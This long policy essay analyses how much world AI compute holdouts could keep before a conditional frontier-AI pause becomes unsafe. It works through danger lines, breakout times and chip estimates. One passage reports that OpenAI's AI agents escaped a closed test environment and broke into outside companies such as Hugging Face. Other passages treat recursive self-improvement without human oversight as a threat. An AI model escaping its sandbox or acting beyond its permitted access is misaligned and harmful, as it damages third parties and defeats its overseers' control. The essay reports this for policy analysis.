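# How much computing power can stay outside an AI pause before the pause becomes unsafe

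## What a conditional pause is and why holdouts decide its threshold

An AI pause is a commitment to stop building stronger frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for some period, while existing models stay in use. In a conditional pause, a state or company makes this commitment in advance, and it takes effect only when enough others have made it too. Treaties have worked this way before. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries had joined that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

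For AI, the nearest counterpart to emissions is computing power, or "compute". Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. A conditional pledge might therefore be to stop once the holders of 80% of the world's AI compute have agreed to stop. The 80% is the activation threshold, and the remaining 20% is the tolerated share. A holdout is a state or developer that has not joined and may carry on, such as a government laboratory in a country that refused to sign. An early signer is one that commits before the threshold is reached, such as an American company that signs when the holders of only 30% have done so.

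An early signer gives up little before the pause takes effect. After that, its risk depends on what the holdouts can do with the compute outside the pause. If the threshold is too low, the signer has to stop work while a capable rival continues, but if it is too high, the pause may never begin.

### Why developers will not stop alone

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) compares the leading AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which all the players would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Everyone may be safer if they all slow down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing customers, influence and technical leadership to the rest.

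In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models restraint between two rival countries. In the model, a country that holds back alone is exposed to the other's progress, but both benefit if they hold back together, because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall while neither falls behind an advancing rival. But a race also remains a stable outcome, and each country still has an incentive to advance in secret. An agreement therefore holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues similarly, without the mathematics, that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained.

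A conditional pledge is one way around this problem, since nobody has to go first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came close to making one in June 2026. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and if the systems for checking this existed. It did not say how many other developers would be enough.

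### The two harms an early signer fears

One fear is that a holdout overtakes the signer. Anthropic wrote of secret defection that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". This loss of position falls on the signer, and the holdout may regard it as a victory. The signer can partly reverse the loss if it learns of the holdout's progress in time to leave the pause and resume development.

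The other fear is that a holdout builds something dangerous to everyone, itself included. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on this danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If a holdout lost control of such a system, it would matter little which country had been ahead. Readers who doubt the extinction scenario can substitute a less extreme one, such as a model that lets a small group design a pandemic virus, without changing the structure of the problem.

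These harms occur at different levels of capability. A holdout overtakes the signers when it passes the paused frontier, which is the capability of the best models when the pause begins. It endangers everyone when it reaches the danger line, a higher level of capability that holdouts must not reach before the participants can respond. If the pause begins well below the danger line, the holdout overtakes the signers first, which gives some warning, but if it begins close to the line, the two events may happen almost together. A government that cares mainly about its rank will therefore usually want a shorter pause, or fewer chips left outside it, than one that cares only about catastrophe.

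A country outside the Paris Agreement adds to climate damage roughly in proportion to its own emissions. In an AI pause, a single holdout that reaches the danger line can undo the restraint of everyone else, however many have signed. The number of signers is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the threshold has to be based on an estimate of what the most capable holdouts could achieve. In a rough estimate of this kind, Scher and colleagues suggest that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that the next closest developer might catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement.

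### What 80% and 95% leave outside

Estimates of what holdouts could build use training compute, which is the number of FLOP spent on the run or runs that produce one model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use.

An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of AI computing power equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100e. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the H100's speed as 990 trillion FLOP per second.

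Besides the final training run, developers also use chips for research and for serving customers. Research compute is the computing power they use for experiments and for AI systems that help with research. If a laboratory makes a thousand small trial runs to settle the recipe for one large run, the trials use research compute and the large run uses training compute. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. A determined holdout could move some of its customer-serving chips to research, so it could use more research compute during a pause than it does now.

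A holdout's progress depends on more than chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and it rises as methods and data improve. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a model that once took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train takes 10²⁴. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as when a company collects millions of answers from a rival's chatbot and trains its own model to imitate them. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributes much of China's recent progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Both help a holdout catch up, but once the leaders pause, it has less and less left to copy.

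Suppose the world's AI chips amount to 10 million H100e. With an activation threshold of 80%, the pause can begin while a fifth of that compute, 2 million H100e, remains outside it. Raising the threshold to 95% cuts the compute outside by three quarters, to 500,000 H100e.

Even so, 500,000 H100e is a great deal of computing power. Running at half their rated speed, those chips would perform about 2.5×10²⁰ FLOP per second. A developer that held them all and could use them for a single run could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about four and a half hours. Whether a twentieth is a safe amount to leave outside depends on how far beyond such models AI becomes dangerous, which the percentage alone does not show.

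### The debate in late 2026

Until the summer of 2026, calls for a pause came mostly from campaigners and academics. Then, on July 28, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text. Pacing covers any deliberate control over how fast capability advances, including a pause, but the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and a week later it had more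 than 1,300 signatures, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

The timing was partly due to a security failure that OpenAI had disclosed the week before. Its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, among them the AI platform Hugging Face. In early September the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to agree at once on a pacing framework that was jointly negotiated and open to third-party verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Within two weeks Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that development needed to slow. But the industry's proposals depended on mutual collaboration, and President Trump was pushing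 back (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

By the end of the year the companies were discussing what to limit. In November, Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and describing the measure's drawbacks. Three days later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

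China's participation may be hard to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A freeze at current capabilities would largely have that effect, so the developer just behind the leader has the strongest reason to hold out. Its absence would also harm the signers most.

### What published proposals use as their condition

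Most proposals name the countries that have to take part. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China, which they expect to draw in or restrain nearly everyone else. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the July letter that the two countries "seem like all you'd need to begin with". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some states with much weaker, though not negligible, AI capability stay out. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would require the most signatories, since its treaty would need all member states of the United Nations to sign.

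The draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Two countries with hardly any AI chips could bring it into effect, so the clause offers an early signer no protection against holdouts. The signer's only protection is a right to withdraw, which takes six months.

Other authors make the pause depend on evidence of danger. In 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty that would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when they find the risks unacceptable. It added that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes pausing when developers' evaluations find dangerous capabilities in their models. These conditions determine when a pause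 is needed, but not whether enough developers have joined to make it safe for those who stop.

The closest thing to an activation threshold is a pledge for individuals. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that researchers promise to leave capability work for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies promise the same. The proposal leaves open how many would be enough.

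Numbers for compute are common in this literature, but they don't set the share of world compute, such as 80% or 95%, that a pause must cover before it starts. Miotti and Wasil, like Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which limits the size of a single run. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, but those are shares of each company's own chips. No one appears to have published a derivation of a threshold for world compute, so anyone who proposes one still has to justify it.

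Finke's recommendation for how much notice a state should give before withdrawing suggests how the threshold could be set, because it is based on what a holdout could do and how soon. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice so that signatories can stay ahead, though the figure is open to dispute.

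A compute share has to be worked out the same way, but with more steps. An analyst first sets the danger line and the time participants need to notice a threat and respond. The next step is to count the chips outside the pause and the training runs they could support. From that count, the analyst estimates how long holdouts would take to reach the paused frontier and how fast they could advance beyond it without a stronger model to learn from. These figures determine the tolerated share, which is the largest share of world compute that holdouts could have and still be short of the danger line after the pause has ended and participants have had time to respond. The activation threshold is 100% minus the tolerated share.

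## Setting the danger line and the time that must be kept in hand

Holdouts must stay short of the danger line until the pause has ended and participants have had time to respond. As a formula, this safety condition is:

L + G/v ≥ P + R

L is the number of years the holdouts need, from the start of the pause, to reach the paused frontier. G is the distance from that frontier to the danger line, measured in the years the leading developers would have needed to cover it at their speed just before the pause. The relative speed v is the holdouts' speed beyond the paused frontier divided by that pre-pause speed, so they need G/v years to get from the frontier to the danger line. P is the length of the pause in years, and R is the time participants need to notice a threat and respond.

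Suppose the holdouts need one year to catch up (L = 1), the danger line is two years' worth of progress beyond that (G = 2), the pause lasts five years (P = 5) and participants need one year to respond (R = 1). The holdouts must then take at least six years to reach the danger line. Catching up takes one year, so the remaining two years' worth of progress must take at least five years, and their relative speed can be at most 2/5, or 0.4. At a relative speed of 0.5, they would reach the line on the day the pause ended, leaving participants no time to respond.

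In general, v can be at most G/(P + R − L). A short enough pause is safe whatever the holdouts' speed. If the pause lasts six months and participants can respond in another six, holdouts who need a year to catch up cannot pass the paused frontier before participants respond. For longer pauses, the limit on v matters, and v depends largely on how much compute is outside the pause.

### Candidates for the danger line

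One candidate for the danger line is the full automation of coding. The AI Futures Project recommends slowing down sharply from about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. A model that writes all of a company's code could make the next steps come much faster, though it is not a catastrophe in itself. In the group's illustrative timeline, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives a year and a half after Automated Coder if development continues at full speed.

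The danger line could also be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they are unsure how to make AI pursue the aims they intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

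A government worried about terrorism might instead set the danger line at help with mass-casualty weapons, such as a pandemic virus. AI could cross this line earlier, because it requires skill in one field rather than the ability to run a research program. If the models at the paused frontier can already give such help once their safeguards are removed, G is zero, and a holdout becomes dangerous as soon as it catches up. The pause can then last no longer than L − R, which leaves no time in the reference case.

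The table shows how each choice changes the highest safe speed, with L, P and R as in the reference case. Times run from the end of 2026 to the middle of each forecast year. The forecasts include the effect of AI speeding up research, so these times are only a rough stand-in for years at pre-pause speed.

| Danger line | G (years) | Highest safe v |
|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons, if paused models can already give it | 0 | None |
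| AI that improves AI without people, on forecasts of one to two years | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Full automation of coding, mid-2027 to mid-2030 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| AI that outperforms top experts, 1.5 years after that | 2 to 5 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

Members of a single forecasting group differ by three years on when AI will fully automate coding. That is twice the gap they suggest between automated coding and expert-level AI, so whose forecast is used can matter more than which of these two milestones is set as the danger line.

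### Why G is hard to measure

Unlike temperature, AI capability has no scale with equal units, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, so nobody can measure how far a model is from a danger line. Counting the distance in years avoids the need for such a scale, but it makes G depend on a forecast.

It also makes G depend on how fast the frontier is moving, which is uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that would have taken two years at the earlier speed would take about 18 months at the low end of that range and eight months at the high end.

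Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway. Participants in a pause would have the same reason for secrecy, since information that helps measure G may also help the holdouts.

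An analyst has to measure G and v against the same speed. Suppose the leaders' own AI has doubled their pace and a holdout has no comparable help. Measured against the leaders' new pace, G and the holdout's v both halve, so G/v is unchanged. Dividing the new G by the old v would halve the estimate of the time the holdout needs and make the pause look more dangerous than it is.

Tests of the models themselves are becoming less useful for this purpose. A test can show that a model is below a danger line only if the model fails it, and by early 2026 models were passing most of METR's software tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research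 are getting harder to measure.

Models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). G may therefore be small if the line is set at automated coding, and larger if it is set at AI that chooses its own research directions.

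Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct gauge of the self-improvement line, which is how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Pretraining loss would be a poorer gauge because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore be at different distances from the danger line.

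Whatever its true value, G shrinks while the frontier keeps moving. If the pause in the reference case starts a year later, G falls from two years to one, and the highest safe v falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A further six-month delay lowers the highest safe v to 0.1. This is a particular problem for a conditional pause, because years may pass between the first signature and meeting the threshold. A threshold that was safe when chosen may be too low by the time the pause takes effect, so a pledge would need a way to raise it.

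### A breakout time modeled on the Iran nuclear deal

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base a pause on breakout time, which is how long a determined developer would need to reach the danger line from what it already has. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits meant that, for at least ten years, Iran's declared facilities would have taken at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

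The negotiators reached that figure by limiting both Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the uranium it could start from. Iran could install 6,104 centrifuges and use 5,060 of them for enrichment. It could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains. For AI, chips correspond to the centrifuges and the best permitted model to the stockpile.

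The proposal sets a minimum breakout time of two to three years. Its danger line is fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological weapons attacks. The limit applies to a skilled, well-funded team that starts from the best models the pause allows, so L is zero and breakout time is G/v. The author thought full self-improvement was only one to two years away at the speed of progress at the time. If G is one year and the target is three, a rogue team must be held to a third of the pre-pause speed or less.

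The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict. The author wants to be confident that the pause will actually give at least one year, so that slow-moving institutions have time to react. If the estimate turns out to be three times too long, a pause designed to give three years would still give one, while a pause designed to give one year would give only four months.

A pause can allow more chips if it permits only a weaker model, because a weaker model increases G, which leaves room for a higher v. The proposal suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and some number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only Anthropic's less advanced Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The author would go as far as destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, the learned numbers that make them work. This can push the starting point back only about as far as the best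 open models, which anyone can download and which the author put six to eight months behind the leaders.

The limits would also tighten over time. The authority running the pause could withdraw its most capable permitted model if a more efficient training method leaked, and could cut the number of chips any one organization may hold if someone released a model above the limit.

The proposal calls its one-year minimum somewhat arbitrary, as any threshold would be, and partly justifies it by noting that many organizations hold top-level meetings once a year. The original nuclear figure had a similar history. *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean*, from the Wisconsin Project, a nonproliferation group, traces it to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, a former White House adviser, who described a year's notice as a compromise the administration would accept. By that October, Secretary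 of State John Kerry was calling it "a very clear standard".

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

As the proposal itself notes, AI development differs from uranium enrichment mainly in that a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half quicker to enrich. With AI, the last fifth of the way to the danger line should therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

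The last step to a bomb is also short, but the reason is that little enrichment work remains, not that the centrifuges speed up. Goldston (March 2026) calculated in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that Iran had done about 55,330 units of enrichment work to produce its stock of 60% enriched uranium. Enriching all of it to the 90% used in weapons would take only 564 more units, about 1% of the work already done. Because this work can be measured in units, Goldston could also calculate that one set of 175 advanced centrifuges would produce enough uranium for one weapon every 25 days. There is no such unit for the research that would turn a paused model into a dangerous one.

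A constant v leaves this acceleration out. Suppose a holdout in the reference case starts at the safe speed of 0.4, but its improving models double its speed halfway to the danger line. The first half of the distance takes two and a half years, and the second takes one and a quarter. Including the year spent catching up, the holdout reaches the danger line after four years and nine months, three months before the pause ends. The v in the safety condition must therefore be the average speed over the whole distance, and a holdout that looks slow in its first year may still break the condition. An analyst who takes G from a forecast that already includes this acceleration should not add it again.

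The Iranian case also shows how breakout estimates go wrong. The one-year figure covered only declared facilities, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. For AI, v must therefore allow for chips nobody has counted. US officials later said that returning to all the original limits would have restored less than a year of breakout time, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges after the United States left the deal in 2018. Similarly, if a model's weights were destroyed, its developers would still know how to build another.

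The nuclear figure understated how long Iran would have needed to get a bomb, because it measured only the time to make the material for one and not the time to build a working weapon. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* calls such timelines useful for comparing scenarios but an oversimplification for this reason. There may be a similar delay between training a dangerous model and the harm it does, since someone still has to make the virus. Counting on that delay would be unwise with self-improving AI, which may become dangerous while it is still inside the developer's laboratory.

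### How long participants need to respond

R has to cover noticing that a holdout is close, confirming it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. Critics of the Iran deal doubted that a year was enough for all this. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* argues that officials would have to put any sign of a violation through a bureaucratic process before they could act on it.

The time needed also depends on the planned response. Samore thought a year was more than enough to destroy an enrichment plant, but the Wisconsin Project argued that new sanctions could not work that quickly, so the one-year target depended on the threat of force. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-677*) likewise complained that by the time anyone raised the alarm, military action would probably be the only option left. Participants who rule out force in an AI pause should therefore use a larger R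 than those who would attack a data center.

Participants can also resume development themselves, an option with no nuclear counterpart. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that the United States could slow down alone for a while, since it could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Participants who have kept their chips and staff could restart without building anything first. During the pause, the chips could continue serving customers, which would pay for them and keep them in working order.

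Resuming development addresses the participants' fear of being overtaken, but it does not stop a holdout from losing control of a dangerous system, and it adds more developers approaching the danger line. It helps against catastrophe only if the participants' stronger models can be used for defense, or if the threat of resuming persuades the holdout to stop. A government that worries mainly about being overtaken can therefore use a smaller R than one that fears a catastrophe.

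In a five-year pause, changing R has a modest effect on the highest safe v. In the reference case, cutting R from one year to three months raises the highest safe v from 0.4 to 0.47, and doubling R to two years lowers it to 0.33. By comparison, halving G halves the highest safe v.

### The risk from idle chips

The chips that let participants resume quickly could also allow a very fast race if the pause collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. Under that plan, software progress stops around 2030 while the world goes on building chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the pause collapsed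 in 2033, that period would be about 25 times faster, and a year of progress might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the period would be about 600 times faster, and a year of progress might take less than a day.

One reader who replied to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. An experiment may need a week to give its result, for example. That makes a year of progress in a day hard to believe, but a much smaller speed-up would still matter. If the participants' chips grew only tenfold during a five-year pause and the same ratio applied, they could cover the two years to the danger line in about five months.

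The AI Futures Project agrees that idle compute is dangerous and proposes letting each country destroy the other's data centers if it detects a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. Racing would look less damaging, and with progress that fast, even a few days' delay might be too long. With enough idle compute, the R that participants need falls from months to days.

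How serious this is depends on what happens when developers restart. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities, in which developers either jump back to the trend they would have followed without the pause or resume at their old speed from where they stopped. The author expects something in between, without knowing where, but gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and they use the models and revenue from one generation to build the next, and a pause interrupts both processes.

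In the reference case, participants who resume at the old speed after a five-year pause are still two years from the danger line. If they instead return to the old trend, they recover five years of progress and pass the line almost at once. Recovering 40% of the lost progress would be enough to reach it. A quick return to the old trend makes resuming an effective answer to a holdout, but it also makes a collapse of the pause most dangerous, so an analyst cannot assume a quick restart when choosing R and a slow one when judging the risk from idle chips.

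Participants could reduce the risk by keeping their existing chips but building no more. Forethought leans toward banning new chips and chip factories while allowing slow progress in software, partly because lifting such a ban later would be easier than destroying data centers already built. But better software, unlike data centers, can leak to secret projects, which would raise v for the holdouts.

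## Converting the holdouts' chips into training runs

Holdouts' progress depends partly on how many chips they have and how much training those chips can do. In a large training run, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so it runs below its rated speed. At 40% of its rated 990 trillion FLOP per second, one H100 performs about 1.25×10²² FLOP a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of frontier training in 2026, takes about 8,000 H100-years, or 8,000 chips for a year or 96,000 for a month.

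### How much a small share can train

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the world had 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026. The reference case rounds this to 20 million. The table shows what holdouts could do with different shares of that total.

| Holdouts' share | H100e | FLOP per year | Time for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
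| 0.25% | 50,000 | 6.3×10²⁶ | 58 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2.5×10²⁷ | 15 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 1.25×10²⁸ | 3 days |
| 20% | 4 million | 5×10²⁸ | 18 hours |

These times assume that one developer controls all the holdouts' chips and can link them for a single run, but several developers usually share a country's chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much total compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If five equal developers shared 5% of world compute, each would need the 15 days shown in the 1% row. However, a government that saw the pause as its chance to catch up could make them pool their chips.

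The world stock has grown since March. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the stock would reach about 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, and each share in the table would allow twice as much training.

The conversion could be wrong by a factor of two, because chips run faster when they do less precise arithmetic. The 990 trillion figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch converts chips to H100e by their 8-bit speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit, so a holdout that trained in 8-bit could halve the times in the table. Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong. A Rubin chip would therefore do 16-bit training at less than half the speed its H100e rating implies.

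### How large a frontier run is

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models took. In his December article, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He acknowledged that publishing the figure would help competitors.

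Nesov thinks Anthropic's biggest models probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and he uses 3×10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. A holdout with 1% of world compute could do a run of that size in 44 days. He guesses that Anthropic's next, larger run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will use 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. The same holdout could finish that in about seven months.

A holdout might also need more compute than Anthropic to train an equally capable model. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If a holdout needed five times as much compute, a 10²⁶ run would become a 5×10²⁶ run, which 1% of world compute could still finish in two and a half months.

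A holdout with even 1% of world compute therefore has enough for the final training run of a model that matches those of 2026. If such a holdout is slow to match them, it must lack research compute, methods or skilled people. A laboratory with the complete recipe for a frontier model, the data, and engineers who had trained one before could reproduce the model within weeks. Without these, it has to discover what works, and most of its attempts will fail.

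On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would let developers publish better training methods because it assumes that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training needs fewer chips than Plan A assumes, smaller and better-hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that the pause in Plan A could not last as long.

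Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose training a model at the danger line takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of the run in the table. A holdout with 1% of world compute would need four years of uninterrupted training, most of a five-year pause. One with 0.25% would need 16 years, and one with 5% would need less than ten months. A shortage of training compute could therefore still hold back the smallest holdouts if the danger line is far beyond today's models, although better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

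### What the training figure leaves out

Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN cites. But a figure for one model's training leaves out research compute and failed runs. It may also leave out the compute used to prepare for reinforcement learning, such as generating practice problems and checking that they can be solved. A holdout that wants thousands of copies of its new model to work as AI researchers also needs chips to run them.

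Anthropic's spending suggests how much more computing power an AI company uses in total than a single training run requires. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs $140 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest has to cover serving customers, experiments and every other model.

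A holdout's final training run can take a small part of its computing power. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, a holdout could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five months on a tenth of its chips and keep the other 180,000 for research. If the rest of the world used a similar fraction of its chips for research, the holdout would have less than a fiftieth as much research compute, though how much that would slow it is a separate question.

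### How much compute China has

China is the most important potential holdout. Epoch's figures, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, show that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A tenth of the reference stock is 2 million H100e, enough for a 10²⁶ run every day and a half.

With these shares, the countries other than China could together meet an 80% threshold but not a 95% one. The United States and China could also meet the 80% threshold by themselves, which would leave about 3.6 million H100e in other countries outside the pause.

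The threshold counts computing power rather than chips, which matters because counting chips would nearly double China's weight. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data. Many of those chips are weaker models.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two methods, and both give somewhat higher estimates than Epoch's. Adding up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity gives about 2.7 million H100e. Working backward from the computing that China's AI industry appears to do gives about 2.8 million, though the author describes this method as less precise. The first total includes chips that Chinese companies use but do not own, which may explain much of the difference from Epoch's figure.

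### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch estimated the quantity of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The largest case involved employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch then estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of vendors and the volumes they handled, which gave about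 700,000 H100e.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. Trade records provide some independent evidence. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

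This uncertainty affects the threshold even if China signs. If China declared its other chips but hid the smuggled ones, between 1.5% and 8% of the reference stock would remain outside the pause. Under a 95% threshold, which allows 5% to stay outside, those hidden chips alone could exceed the limit.

### Legal imports and domestic production

Legal imports depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, and sold the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s before Washington required a license in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports.

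Tom's Hardware reported that by 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market and expected no revenue from it. Forecasts that count on large legal imports in 2026 therefore look doubtful. The market researcher TrendForce had projected in December that Chinese suppliers would capture only about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, leaving a large share for foreign chips.

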